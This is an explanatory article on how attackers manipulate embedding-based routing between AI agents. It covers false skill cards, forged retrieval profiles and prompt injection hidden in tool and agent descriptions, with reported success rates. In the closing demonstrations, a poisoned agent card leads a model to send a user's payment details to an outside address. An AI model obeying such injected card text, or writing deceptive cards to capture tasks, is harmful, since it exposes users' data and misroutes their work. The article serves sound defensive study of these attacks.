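# Adversarial manipulation of embedding-based routing between AI agents

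## How agents find one another through embeddings

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, such as calling tools or messaging other agents. Few agents have every skill that a long task needs, so developers join them into networks. A planning agent might send a foreign invoice to a translation agent, then pass the translation to an accounting agent. At each handover, a component called the router decides where the work goes. Depending on the system, it chooses among agents, tools or language models.

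In a small network, the router can follow a list that a programmer wrote. That stops working when the agents come from many companies and change from week to week, so many designs match requests to agents by meaning. Software converts the request and each agent's description into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and sends the work to the agent whose embedding is closest to the request's. An attacker can manipulate this routing by planting text or numbers that send work to the wrong agent. The attacker's success depends on how the matching works and which of its inputs the attacker can write.

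### From request to delivery

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. An embedding model, usually a neural network much smaller than the agents themselves, computes these numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Developers typically train the model on pairs of related texts, such as a question and its answer, so that it places paired texts close together and unrelated texts farther apart.

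An embedding is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow from a common starting point. Routers usually compare two such arrows by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The dot product u · v multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and |u| is the length of u. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Dividing by the lengths cancels their effect, so only direction matters. Many systems scale every vector to length 1 beforehand, which makes the dot product equal to the similarity.

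An agent's vector is usually computed from the text of its agent card, a self-written profile that gives the agent's identity, skills and address. A registry is a searchable directory of these cards or of tool descriptions. The build guide for Agent Finder, an agent search project, describes the usual process. The registry embeds the text of each entry and stores the vector with the entry's identifier and address. When a request comes in, the registry embeds that too, finds the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity, converts the similarities to scores from 0 to 100 and returns a ranked list.

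Suppose the request is "Put this invoice into French" and embeddings have two numbers instead of several hundred. The request's embedding is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Three agents have cards in the registry.

| Agent | Vector | Dot product with the request | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.96 |
| Accountant | (0, 1) | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 | 0.80 |
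| Weather agent | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.60 |

The translator is the closest match, at an angle of about 16 degrees from the request, compared with 37 for the accountant and 53 for the weather agent. A simple router would send the invoice straight to the translator. Other routers keep the top-k, the k entries that score highest, and pass them to a final selector, a language model that reads them and chooses one. With k = 2, the final selector would see the translator and the accountant and could choose either. It could not choose the weather agent, because the router would have eliminated it before any language model read its card.

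Delivery comes last, and the router need not carry the work itself. In the scheme that Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Security Requirements for Intent-based Agent Routing*, propose, a gateway does the matching and returns the chosen agent's identity, address and public key. The requesting agent then opens an encrypted connection to the chosen agent and sends the sensitive part of the task directly, so the gateway never holds it. (The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the standards body IETF. It had an expiry date of 11 October 2026 and is not a standard.)

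A score of 0.96 means that the embeddings of two texts point in nearly the same direction. Nobody has checked that the translator can translate, which is why false skill descriptions work. The ranking is also relative, so a newcomer whose card scored 0.97 would get the invoice instead, even if the translator hadn't changed.

The final selector is a language model that reads agent cards, so it is vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) lists leaked data and unauthorised tool use among the consequences. Similarity search cannot follow instructions because it only does arithmetic on embeddings. A pipeline with both stages can therefore fail at either one for different reasons, and a fix for one may not help the other.

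### Why large networks search vectors

An alternative is to show every card to a capable model and let it choose. According to Bu, Courtney and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification*, most language models currently select tools this way, with all the descriptions in the context window, the text a model can take in at once. If each card takes 200 tokens (words or parts of words), ten thousand cards take two million tokens, which the model has to process again for each request. Bu and colleagues, who work at Google, GoDaddy, Microsoft and Hugging Face, want discovery to reach thousands or millions of entries, so they move the choice from the model to a search service.

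With vectors, that search takes little computation. The registry embeds each card once, and each new request then requires one embedding plus one dot product per card. In a very large registry even the dot products add up, so engineers build an index that avoids most of them. A common one is the hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) graph, which links each vector to some of its near neighbours and keeps sparser layers of long-range links on top. A search starts in the top layer, moves repeatedly to a neighbour closer to the request, and drops down a layer when no neighbour is closer. It visits a small fraction of the vectors, but the result is approximate and the search occasionally misses the nearest vector.

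Embedding search takes little compute, but that does not make it accurate. In *Agent Discovery in Internet of Agents*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated a pool of 4,000 agents and measured how often each search method ranked the right one first. Embedding search did so 36% of the time and keyword search 35%. Their own method, which trains a model to produce compact agent codes directly from a request, reached 58%. The exact gap is somewhat uncertain because all three figures come from one simulation by a team with a method to promote. Still, if the first result is wrong more often than right, it makes sense to keep several candidates and have a final selector read them, largely to correct the errors of the initial search.

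### Two designs

*Federation of Agents*, a system from the physics laboratory CERN, keeps one central router. In the design of Giusti, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Federation of Agents*, each agent publishes a "versioned capability vector", which is in fact a bundle of six items:

- an embedding of a plain-language description of its abilities
- a compressed list of discrete skills
- its resource needs and service guarantees, such as response time
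- flags for the policies it complies with
- an embedding of its specification, the document that states its goals and rules
- a version number, which rises with every update

The agents broadcast their updates, and a coordinating agent, the orchestrator, stores the vectors in an HNSW index split into shards. When a task arrives, the orchestrator asks suitable agents to propose ways of dividing it, merges the proposals into subtasks, and scores each agent for each subtask. The score is the product of four factors: the similarity between the subtask and the agent's abilities, a policy check worth 1 or 0, a factor that shrinks as the resource mismatch grows, and the cosine similarity of the specifications. In the invoice example, the score of a translator without permission to handle financial records would fall from 0.96 to 0, and the accountant would rank first. The orchestrator then assigns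 agents to maximise the sum of these scores, weighted by each agent's performance.

Giusti and colleagues tested the system on the 1,000 medical conversations of HealthBench Hard, a benchmark that grades answers against criteria written by physicians. It scored 0.13 out of 1, which was 13 times the score of the best single agent and 6.5 times that of an ensemble that merely averaged the agents' answers. Random assignment of subtasks did markedly worse, so the matching seems to have helped. But the federation had only four agents, all with specifications in general medicine. With so few vectors, the index had none to skip, so the test is little evidence of how routing would work among thousands of agents. Giusti and colleagues also leave open the problems of agents that deliberately misrepresent their capabilities and groups of fake agents under one controller. The policy flags do not solve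 these problems by themselves, because they are part of the same profile that the agent publishes about itself.

Semantic Potential Field Routing does without the central router. Qin, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SPFR*, let each agent advertise its capability embeddings, together with its load, price and a trust value, to agents within a fixed number of network hops, two by default. Each agent keeps a local table of the advertisements it has received. When it holds a task it gives every suitable executor in the table a utility U between 0 and 1, made up of 70% semantic fit, 15% spare capacity and 15% low price. It then discounts the utility by the distance in hops, h:

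potential = U × exp(−0.08 h)

The task moves one hop towards the executor with the highest potential, and the next agent repeats the calculation with its own table.

Because each agent repeats the comparison, a task can be routed toward an executor that the first agent doesn't know about. Suppose the first agent's table lists executor A, with utility 0.80 two hops away, and executor B, with utility 0.75 one hop away. Their potentials are 0.68 and 0.69, so the task goes to B. But B's table also lists C, which has utility 0.90, is two hops from B, and is missing from the first agent's table. From B, C has a potential of 0.77 against B's own 0.75, so B forwards the task instead of carrying it out.

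Qin and colleagues simulated this on three real network layouts with 40, 74 and 113 nodes. The method kept 97.6% of the utility of a reference scheme that searches the entire network for each task, and it sent about 81 times fewer messages in response to requests. The saving is smaller after counting the regular advertisements that both schemes need, with the method sending roughly 296 messages per task and the reference scheme 597. When they removed semantic fit, which is measured with embeddings, from the utility, performance fell by 6%, more than when they removed either of the other two terms, load and price.

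Qin and colleagues also prove that a task never travels in a loop, provided that the routing tables are consistent and don't change while the task moves. The simulations add departing agents, failing links and outdated tables, which are all non-malicious faults. An attacker could instead send a deliberately false advertisement, and each agent that received it would use it to make its own routing decision. Spreading the decision over many agents removes the single router that an attacker could take over, but it also leaves no agent with a view of the whole network.

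### Which deployed systems use embeddings

The two protocols that agents most often use to reach each other and their tools do not specify how to match a request to an agent or tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, standardises how an agent uses a tool or data source. A program that offers tools through MCP is an MCP server. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, standardises how one agent delegates work to another. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), version 1.0 froze on 12 March 2026, and in August the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation.

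A2A defines four objects: the agent card, the task, the message (made of text, data or links) and the artifact, which is the task's output. A client can see another agent's card and the progress of the task it requested, but not that agent's tools, memory or plans. An agent publishes its card at a fixed path on its own web domain, and clients can also get cards from a registry or from their own settings. According to the A2A project's discovery page, the client reads the card to judge whether the agent suits the task. None of this requires an embedding, so embedding the cards is a design choice by whoever builds the router.

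Some discovery systems do not use vectors. According to Guo and colleagues, clients of the official MCP Registry list and filter its entries. Wibowo and Polyzos report that the directory of AGNTCY, an open project for agent infrastructure, sorts agents by a fixed taxonomy of skills and finds them through a distributed hash table, a lookup structure spread over many machines. In the IETF's *Agent Identity and Discovery (AID)*, another Internet-Draft, the client starts with a domain name it already knows and looks up the agent's address in the domain name system. Attacks on similarity scores do not work against an exact lookup like this, though name lookups have security problems of their own.

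Bu and colleagues published version 0.5 of the Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) specification as a draft in May 2026. Under ARD, a publisher hosts a catalogue file on its website, and registries crawl these files and answer plain-language searches. Each entry may contain sample queries, ideally two to five, from which registries can build embeddings, though ARD does not require them to. The publisher supplies both the description and the queries that the registry will index, as in the entry that Buytaert wrote for a personal website in *Helping agents discover my site search with Agentic Resource Discovery*. AGNTCY (2026) points out that the specification defines the form of the search but leaves storage, identity and routing to whoever builds the registry. Each search result comes with a relevance score from 0 to 100. Bu and colleagues warn that software must not read this score as a rating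 of trust or safety.

Working registries already offer search by meaning. AWS Agent Registry, which is in preview, combines semantic search with keyword matching, according to AWS. InfoQ (2026) gives the example of a search for "payment processing" that returns tools labelled "billing" or "invoicing". The reference page for the registry's *SearchRegistryRecords* command lists semantic, keyword and combined queries. Microsoft reports that Hugging Face's Discover tool searches thousands of skills, applications and MCP servers by meaning, and that GitHub's agent finder loads an entry into the model's context only when a prompt calls for it. Both tools build on Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD). Google Cloud's Agent Registry also supports ARD, according to Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification*.

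"Semantic search" nearly always means embeddings. When a registry combines them with keyword matching, as Amazon's does, an entry's rank depends partly on its words and less on embedding similarity. An attack tested on pure cosine ranking may therefore do better or worse against such a registry.

### Who can write what

An attacker needs a way to put text or numbers into the system. Five kinds of access allow this, and they differ in who has them and which part of the pipeline they reach.

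*Card access* is the ability to write one's own agent card or tool description. In an open network, almost anyone has it. The ARD draft includes a path for solo developers that doesn't require a cloud account or elaborate proof of identity. A company registry can be stricter. AWS makes a record discoverable only after a curator approves it, and other registries check the publisher's identity. A card affects the pipeline at two points. Its text determines the vector that the search compares, and the final selector reads that text if the card makes the top-k.

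*Document access* is the ability to add to a store that other agents search, such as a company wiki, a database of past cases or a shared memory. Agents commonly search these stores with embeddings, so documents are matched to requests in the same way as cards. Retrieval poisoning is adding content so that it comes up for requests the attacker has chosen. The added document changes what an agent reads while doing the task, or what a router reads if it consults the store before choosing an agent, whereas a card competes for the task itself.

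Anyone who can send the network a request has *request access*, which often means every user. A request determines the vector that the router compares with the stored vectors, but doesn't change the stored vectors themselves. In the worked example, changing the request moves the point (0.6, 0.8) but not the three agents. If there is a final selector, it also reads the request.

An agent that already takes part in the work has *message access*. Its output becomes input to another agent, and sometimes to the router. In *Federation of Agents*, for instance, agents propose the subtasks that the orchestrator then embeds and assigns, so a participant can influence what the router matches next. Message access is harder to get than request access, because a router must first have selected the attacker's agent, or the attacker must have compromised an agent that was already taking part.

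*Vector access* is the ability to set the numbers in an embedding directly. Several designs give it to agents. In Yan and colleagues' scheme, an agent offering a service constructs the vector it registers, and an agent making a request computes the vector it sends. *Semantic Potential Field Routing* likewise has agents advertise embeddings instead of descriptions. Yan and colleagues also consider an intruder who gains vector access by breaking in and overwrites or deletes entries in the gateway's routing table. A registry that computes the embeddings limits everyone to vectors that some text can produce and keeps that text for inspection, whereas an entry supplied by an agent need not correspond to any text. As a remedy, Yan and colleagues have the gateway test each registered vector against the field of work that a trusted authority has certified for the agent.

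Attackers with the same access can differ in what they know. Of two attackers who can only submit a card, one might know which embedding model the registry runs and be able to calculate scores in advance, while the other sees only which results come back.

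## False skill descriptions that attract tasks

The simplest way to misuse card access is to register an agent with a card that claims skills the agent doesn't have, then wait for the router to send it work. The card needs no hidden instructions, because a similarity router ranks cards by how closely they match the request. Once a task arrives, the attacker can ignore it, do it badly, or read any data that came with it.

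### Declared and actual skill

A similarity score does not depend on what the agent can do. Suppose the weather agent from the invoice example copied the translator's card word for word. The embedding model would give both agents the vector (0.8, 0.6), both would score 0.96, and the router could not use the scores to select the agent that can translate. A better embedding model would not help, since it would also give identical texts identical vectors.

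Declared and actual skill often differ even without an attack. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare tool descriptions with the code behind them. They found mismatches in 1,907 tools, 9.93% of the 19,200 they collected and 11.2% of those with a description. Of the 2,214 servers, 35% had at least one such tool. The most common mismatch was overclaiming, where the description includes something the code doesn't do. In a more extreme case, a tool was described as providing local weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates.

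These figures are probably about right for the servers in the sample, which were all written in Python. When Shi and colleagues checked 400 of the results by hand, 96% of the mismatches their checker reported were real. Some mismatches may simply come from outdated documentation or unfinished features. The checker needs the source code, which a router usually doesn't have.

Even with no attacker present, a close match between a request and an agent's accurate description is a weak guide to how well the agent performs. *AgentSearchBench* (Wu, Mammadli and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 10,000 real agents, ran candidates on 2,952 tasks and used a language model to grade the results. Only 38% of the top five agents returned by the best search method, an embedding model trained to find tools, had completed the task. For broad goals without concrete inputs, the best method's figure was 23%.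 The study ran only about 20 candidates per task, so some capable agents probably counted as failures.

An inflated claim doesn't stand out either. *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sampled 32,000 agent descriptions from three public marketplaces. At least 23% went beyond the agent's function, inputs, outputs and conditions of use, for example by claiming unlimited ability. According to the paper, marketplaces review an agent's implementation and compliance before listing it, but no criterion rules out claims of broad coverage or high reliability. A filter that rejected descriptions with inflated claims would therefore reject many honest agents too.

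### One false card among 527 tools

*Skill Description Deception Attack against Task Routing in Internet of Agents* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how highly a false card can rank. The experiment added one malicious agent to 527 real tools from MCP servers, which served as the honest entries. The requests were 900 multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, 100 from each of nine subjects: mathematics, algebra, physics, computer science, computer security, finance, law, medicine and history. Five search methods ranked all 528 entries for each question.

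The assumed attacker can read the public cards and register an agent, but cannot change the router or anyone else's card. He et al. had a language model write a false card for each subject and tune it to the kind of question users might ask. They counted the attack as a success when the malicious agent ranked first. A random ranking would put it first for about two of the 900 questions. They also tried four simpler kinds of false card: one that exaggerates the agent's abilities, one stuffed with keywords, one with a generic description, and one that impersonates an honest agent.

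| Search method | Tuned card | Exaggeration | Keyword stuffing | Generic description | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 68.00% | 6.67% | 10.00% | 0.00% | 4.22% |
| E5 | 50.22% | 11.11% | 26.22% | 1.11% | 10.22% |
| BGE | 68.00% | 44.44% | 58.22% | 3.33% | 40.00% |
| Qwen3 | 67.11% | 31.11% | 30.67% | 0.00% | 24.44% |
| BCE | 75.33% | 38.67% | 38.89% | 1.11% | 23.78% |

These are averages over the nine subjects. The highest single result was 98%, for algebra questions under the embedding model BGE.

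Generic descriptions almost never ranked first, probably because covering many subjects lowers a card's similarity to each one. As a simplified example, suppose a card covers n unrelated subjects equally, the subjects' embeddings are at right angles to each other, and the card's embedding points along their average. Its cosine similarity with each subject is then 1/√n, which is 0.58 for three subjects and 0.33 for nine. Real embeddings are rarely at right angles, so similarity falls less in practice, but a card that lists every skill still tends to rank below one that lists a single relevant skill.

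BM25 is the only method of the five that doesn't use embeddings. It ranks entries by the words they share with the request and gives more weight to rare words. The tuned card did as well under BM25 as under BGE, so a router that ranks agents by their own descriptions is exposed however it compares the texts. The simpler tricks did badly under BM25, perhaps because it adds little to the score for repeated words and lowers the score for long entries.

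It is less clear how much an attacker needs to know. He and colleagues describe a tuning method that relies on routing scores, but their attacker has no privileged access to the router, and they don't explain how the attacker would get the scores. Some registries return scores with their search results, as the ARD draft provides for. The attack might work less well against a registry that returns only names.

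### How much competition the false card faced

The success rates probably overstate what a false card could achieve against real specialists. The 527 tools came from *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark whose tasks cover office work, lifestyle, leisure, finance, travel and shopping, such as analysing a spreadsheet, finding news or watching a stock price. Tools for these tasks are a poor match for exam questions on law or algebra, so a card that merely mentioned the right subject may already have been the closest match. Consistent with this, keyword stuffing won 58% of the questions under BGE, only ten points behind the tuned card.

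He et al. report no comparison with a truthful card for a real algebra agent, so one can't tell how much of the success came from deception. If such a card also ranked first for nearly every algebra question, the 98% would mostly show that no other agent in the registry did algebra.

The experiment also covered only the ranking step, with no final selector, task execution or defence. The malicious agent generally appeared in the top three or top five more often than it ranked first, so a final selector would often have had it among the candidates. The study doesn't show how often the selector would have chosen it.

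Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, tested skills that compete more closely. Skills here are packages of instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. They took 100 from the public registry ClawHub, 20 in each of five categories such as email and tax, so that the rivals in a category did related jobs. They then added a short text to a skill's file, tuned to make the file more similar to a search for the category. This differs from falsely claiming an ability, but it targets the same similarity score.

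When ranked by an OpenAI embedding model, the altered skill reached the top three of its category in 56% of cases and the top ten in 80%. With about 20 rivals, chance would give roughly 15% and 50%. When Saha and colleagues tuned the text on one embedding model and ranked it with another, the rates fell to 14–24% for the top three and 50–62% for the top ten. Against close rivals, the attacker therefore gained much more when they could test texts on the registry's own embedding model.

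Popularity made a difference too. ClawHub's ranking, as Saha and colleagues reproduced it, adds a bonus for downloads to the scores for matching words and meaning:

bonus = 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

If the logarithm is natural, ten downloads add a bonus of 0.19. The tuned text raised similarity by 16% on average, which is an increase of at most 0.14 because similarity cannot exceed 1. A few downloads can therefore outweigh the tuning. In a test on newly published skills, altered versions with no downloads won 94% of comparisons at launch but only 40% an hour later. The download bonus would also put an honest newcomer with a better skill at a disadvantage.

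Saha and colleagues also tested selection by a language model. They gave an agent a task and two skills that did the same thing, one with an extra sentence in its description. In 2,000 trials with each of four models, the agents chose the altered skill 77.6% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Exaggerated abilities and assertive wording worked best. In He and colleagues' similarity rankings, exaggeration was much less effective than the tuned card, so a claim that barely raises an agent's rank may still influence the model that makes the final choice. But because the two skills were equivalent, even a slight preference decided the outcome, and the effect could be much smaller if one candidate were plainly better suited to the task.

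### Forged profiles in federated retrieval

Federated retrieval has a similar weakness. Organisations such as hospitals keep their documents on their own machines, and a central server sends each question to the organisations most likely to hold the answer. The server can't read the documents, so each organisation, called a client, uploads a profile of its collection. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Mu's master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, tested what happens when a client forges that profile, an attack it called routing hijacking.

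Mu simulated 20 clients. Each honest client held up to 30,000 documents on one subject from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. A client's profile was the average of its document embeddings, and the server sent each question to the k clients with the most similar profiles. The malicious client computed its profile from 100 outside documents on the target subject, without holding the documents that the profile implied. The hijack rate is the share of questions for which the server selected at least one malicious client.

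Mu also tested two other kinds of router. One was a small neural network trained to predict which clients are relevant. The other was a language model that read a description of each source in a pool of 157 honest and three malicious sources.

| Router | Malicious clients | Hijack rate, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, physics questions | 1 | 27% | 68% | 82% |
| Cosine similarity, physics questions | 3 | 58% | 87% | 94% |
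| Trained neural network | 1 | 2.3% | 7.0% | 21.7% |
| Trained neural network | 3 | 7.3% | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| Language model | 3 | 73% | 91% | 97% |

In the physics test, the forged profile competed with the honest physics client. With k = 1, a single attacker won 27% of the questions, or up to 33% in other runs in the thesis. With k = 2, it won 68%, probably because the honest client usually stayed in first place and the forged profile came second. These results may be a better guide than He and colleagues' figures to what happens when a real specialist is present, although the two attacks built their false entries differently.

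When each honest client held documents on several subjects, the hijack rate for k = 1 rose from 31% to 80%, because averaging over many subjects moves a client's profile away from each subject. The effect is the same as with generic cards, except that here it weakens the honest clients. Giving each client several averages, one per cluster of similar documents, reduced the rate to 58%.

The trained network resisted forged profiles much better than plain similarity did, which Mu attributes to the network's ability to learn more complex relations between questions and profiles. A single forged profile still got into the top three for 22% of questions, compared with 9% for a profile of random numbers.

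The language model was the easiest to fool, and the attack on it was the crudest, with each malicious source claiming to cover every topic. Such a claim fails under cosine similarity, where generic cards won at most 3.33% of questions in He and colleagues' test. But the language model judged each source separately, by how likely the model was to answer yes rather than no when asked if the source was relevant. A source that claims to cover everything looks relevant to every question. Which false claims work therefore depends on whether a similarity score or a language model evaluates them.

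A high hijack rate does not always mean many bad answers. In a test with three malicious clients that returned false documents, raising k from 1 to 3 increased the number of hijacked questions from 12 to 26 out of 100, but the number of answers that repeated the false information stayed at eight. In another test, where the malicious clients returned documents that lacked the answer, the number of hijacked questions rose from 41 to 124 out of 300, while the number that ended in a refusal or an invented answer fell from 40 to 30. With a larger k, the model that wrote the answer also received documents from honest clients, and it often used those instead. A network that hands the whole task to a single agent would lack this protection.

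### Encrypting and filtering profiles

Some federated systems protect clients' privacy by encrypting the profiles with homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read. The server multiplies the encrypted question by each encrypted profile, and whoever holds the key decrypts the resulting scores. If q is the question's vector and p is the profile that the client supplied, the decrypted score is q · p, apart from tiny rounding errors. An unencrypted router would calculate the same score, so the ranking is the same. Mu measured hijack rates of 33.2%, 81.7% and 93.7% for k = 1, 2 and 3, both with and without encryption.

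Encryption hides a profile from the server but doesn't check it against the client's documents, so a client that forges its profile before encrypting it still gets the full benefit. Encryption can also make the attacker harder to find. In one design that Mu examines, the user can decrypt the retrieved documents but can't see which client sent them, so a user who noticed a false document would not know whom to report.

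Public records have a similar limit. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of storing agents' identities, credentials and declared skills in shared ledgers that are hard to alter unnoticed. Zhu, Li and colleagues caution that a blockchain does not replace checks on meaning or agent safety. A ledger can show who claimed to be a translator and when, but the claim may still be false.

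Mu also tried to detect forged profiles statistically, using three filters from federated learning, where many parties train a model together. One filter, Krum, removes profiles that lie far from the others, and the other two pull extreme values towards the middle. None of them helped when each honest client specialised in one subject. The hijack rate for k = 1 was 29.8% both without a filter and with Krum, and about 32% with either of the others. Honest specialists are themselves outliers, and the filter that clips values around the median altered their profiles more than it altered the forged one.

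Krum cut the hijack rate from 80.5% to zero when the honest clients had mixed collections and therefore similar profiles. But an adaptive attacker got past it and won 44.4% of the questions. Mu had more success with a reputation score based on the documents that clients actually return, which is a form of routing by measured behaviour.

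## Instructions hidden in agent and tool descriptions

A language model makes the final selection by reading the text of the agent cards in the top-k. An attacker can therefore put instructions or sales talk in a card to influence that model. Most of the experiments used tool descriptions instead of agent cards, but a selector model handles both in much the same way.

### Two tests for each entry

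*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested a setup in which the final selector's input contained the user's request, the names and descriptions of the top-k tools, and an instruction to answer with exactly one of those names. Prompt injection is possible because the model receives all of this as one continuous text, even though the developer wrote the instruction and outsiders wrote the descriptions.

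To win a request, the attacker's entry must be similar enough to make the top-k, and the model must then choose it over the other k − 1 entries. The chance of both is

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(chosen, given retrieved)

In the invoice example with k = 2, instructions in the weather agent's card would have no effect, because the card never reaches the final selector. Suppose the agent's owner adds claims about translation, so that the card makes the top two for 60% of translation requests, and the selector chooses it in 90% of those cases. The agent then wins 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of translation requests. If the card always made the top two but the selector chose it only 5% of the time, the agent would win 5% of them.

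Real entries can fail in either way. Shi, Yuan and colleagues wrote malicious tool descriptions in two parts, one to match the requests and one to influence the model. They also tested each part alone on a single task, with GPT-4o as the final selector and k = 5. The last column of the table below is the overall success rate divided by the retrieval rate.

| Description contains | Retrieved | Chosen, out of all requests | Chosen, given retrieved |
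|---|---|---|---|
| Matching part only | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Influencing part only | 65% | 63% | 97% |
| Both parts | 100% | 99% | 99% |

### ToolHijacker

The complete attack, ToolHijacker, assumes very little access. The attacker knows what kind of task to capture and can publish a tool, but can't see the other tools, the users' requests or the value of k, and can't inspect or send test requests to the embedding model or the final selector. The attacker therefore builds a replica of the router from other models and tunes the tool's description on it, hoping that the result carries over to the real router.

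Shi, Yuan and colleagues tested this on two collections of tools, MetaTool with 199 benign entries and ToolBench with 9,650. For each collection they picked seven tasks, wrote one malicious entry per task, and tried 100 wordings of each request. They counted an attack as successful when the final selector chose the malicious tool.

The first version of the attack used malicious entries written by a language model. On MetaTool, the search retrieved the malicious entry for every request, and GPT-4o chose it 96.43% of the time. On ToolBench, the search retrieved it for 95.14% of requests and GPT-4o chose it for 85.14%, or about 89% of the requests for which it was retrieved. Success rates across eight language models ranged from 78% to 99.7%. A second version, which tuned the text with gradients from the attacker's own models, did about as well, with rates between 70% and 100%. In a smaller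 test on one task, entries from both versions ranked in the top five every time with all four embedding models tried.

Without the attack, the eight models in these tests chose a correct MetaTool entry at least 98% of the time, so the malicious entries were displacing suitable tools that the models would almost always have chosen. This makes the results stronger evidence than He and colleagues' 98% for algebra questions, where there may have been no real competitor.

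The same tests included five hand-written injections from earlier work, which told the model what to choose but were barely tailored to the request. With GPT-4o as the final selector, they succeeded between 0.4% and 32% of the time. Shi, Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the search rarely retrieving the injections. An embedding search in front of the final selector therefore gives some incidental protection against crude injections.

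With k = 1, the final selector has only one entry to choose, so the second factor in the formula is close to 1 and the attack's success depends almost entirely on ranking first. ToolHijacker's malicious entry ranked first for 89% of requests, and with k above 3 it was retrieved for 100%. A larger k gives the final selector more legitimate alternatives, but it also lets in a malicious entry that would have ranked second or third.

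The averages are based on only seven malicious entries per collection, regardless of how many ways the requests were worded. Success also depends on how closely the attacker's replica resembles the target, as *ToolFlood* (2026) notes. In one test, a gradient-tuned entry developed on Llama-2-7B was selected for every request when that model was also the final selector, but for only 34% of requests when the final selector was Llama-3-70B.

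### Tests on newer models

The newest of those eight models dates from December 2024. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) repeated ToolHijacker on more recent models and added an attack of their own. They used tasks from MetaTool and from TSABench, a set of real MCP tools that they collected. The attacker again had no access to the target model. Each model was given ten tools with no search beforehand, so the results measure only the second factor in the formula.

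| Final selector | ToolHijacker, MetaTool | ToolHijacker, TSABench | New attack, MetaTool | New attack, TSABench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.65% | 80.85% | 90.07% | 92.13% |
| Qwen3.8 (27B) | 62.41% | 71.63% | 75.18% | 75.18% |

The ten tools included a legitimate one for the same job, so a model choosing at random between the two would pick the malicious one about half the time. Compared with that baseline, 62% is a modest increase and 92% is a large one. With three legitimate tools for the job, the baseline would fall to about 25%, but the new attack still succeeded 76% of the time.

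GPT-5 was easier to mislead than Qwen3.8 in all four comparisons. Even a crude injection with a conspicuous label won 77% of the MetaTool requests with GPT-5, more than with any other model tested. Dai and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason at length may be more sensitive to such signals. Their explanation is a guess based on one model, but the GPT-5 results are evidence against the idea that more capable models will resist these injections. Qwen3.8 was the only model tested that came out in 2026, so the rates may not hold for the strongest current models.

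### Praise without instructions

An entry can influence a final selector without containing instructions. In *MPMA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied sellers of paid MCP servers who want more business than their rivals. They took eight kinds of server, such as weather, time and web search, and gave each malicious server five competitors with the same function. With six equivalent servers, each should receive 16.67% of the requests.

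Adding a blunt superlative to a tool's description won it 100% of requests in almost every combination of server and model. Subtler rewrites in the style of an advertisement won 92% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 79% with DeepSeek-V3, 74% with Qwen3, 63% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22% with GPT-4o. Text that mimicked expert endorsement generally worked best. *MCPXKIT* (2025), a toolkit for analysing MCP security, reports success rates above 70% for descriptions that present the tool as the best option.

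The averages are less precise than they look. Wang and colleagues used ten queries per server, and many results were exactly 0% or 100%. This suggests that a model shown the same six descriptions tends to make the same choice whatever the query. If so, ten queries provide little more information than one.

The advantage may also shrink if manipulation becomes common. In a further test with eight time servers, six had manipulated names or descriptions and two were plain. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini chose a plain server every time, citing its straightforwardness in their replies, while GPT-4o and Qwen3 still chose manipulated ones. Wang and colleagues speculate that so much praise makes the models suspicious. A plain description may also just stand out among six boastful ones, but it's hard to tell because the test covered only one kind of server.

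The line between advertising and an attack is unclear. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Think Twice Before You Act* that honest developers also tune descriptions to help people find their tools. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) studies a less visible case, in which wording in the user's prompt and in a skill's description together influence whether an agent selects the skill. Neither text explicitly tells the agent to choose it, so a defence that looks for instructions would not detect the manipulation.

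### Demonstrations with agent cards

Two security companies have shown, in test systems they built themselves, that the same weakness affects A2A agent cards.

*Agent In the Middle*, by LevelBlue's SpiderLabs security team, describes a proof of concept with four dummy agents on one computer. The rogue agent's card described it as excellent all round and contained a request to choose it for every task. When the tester asked for the value of a pound in dollars, the model identified the currency converter as the most appropriate agent in its written reasoning, but it chose the rogue agent. The test consisted of this single question, so it gives no success rate. The host also showed the model all four cards, whereas a similarity search might have dropped such a generic card before the model saw it.

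Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (March 2026) describes an attack that used a hotel-booking agent's card. A host agent loaded every stored card into its model's context, along with the user's booking request and tools for sending data over the web. Instructions in the malicious card led the model to send the user's name, travel details and payment card details to an outside address. The host then delegated the booking as normal, so the user might not have noticed. Keysight gives no success rate, and the article promotes a product that simulates the attack.

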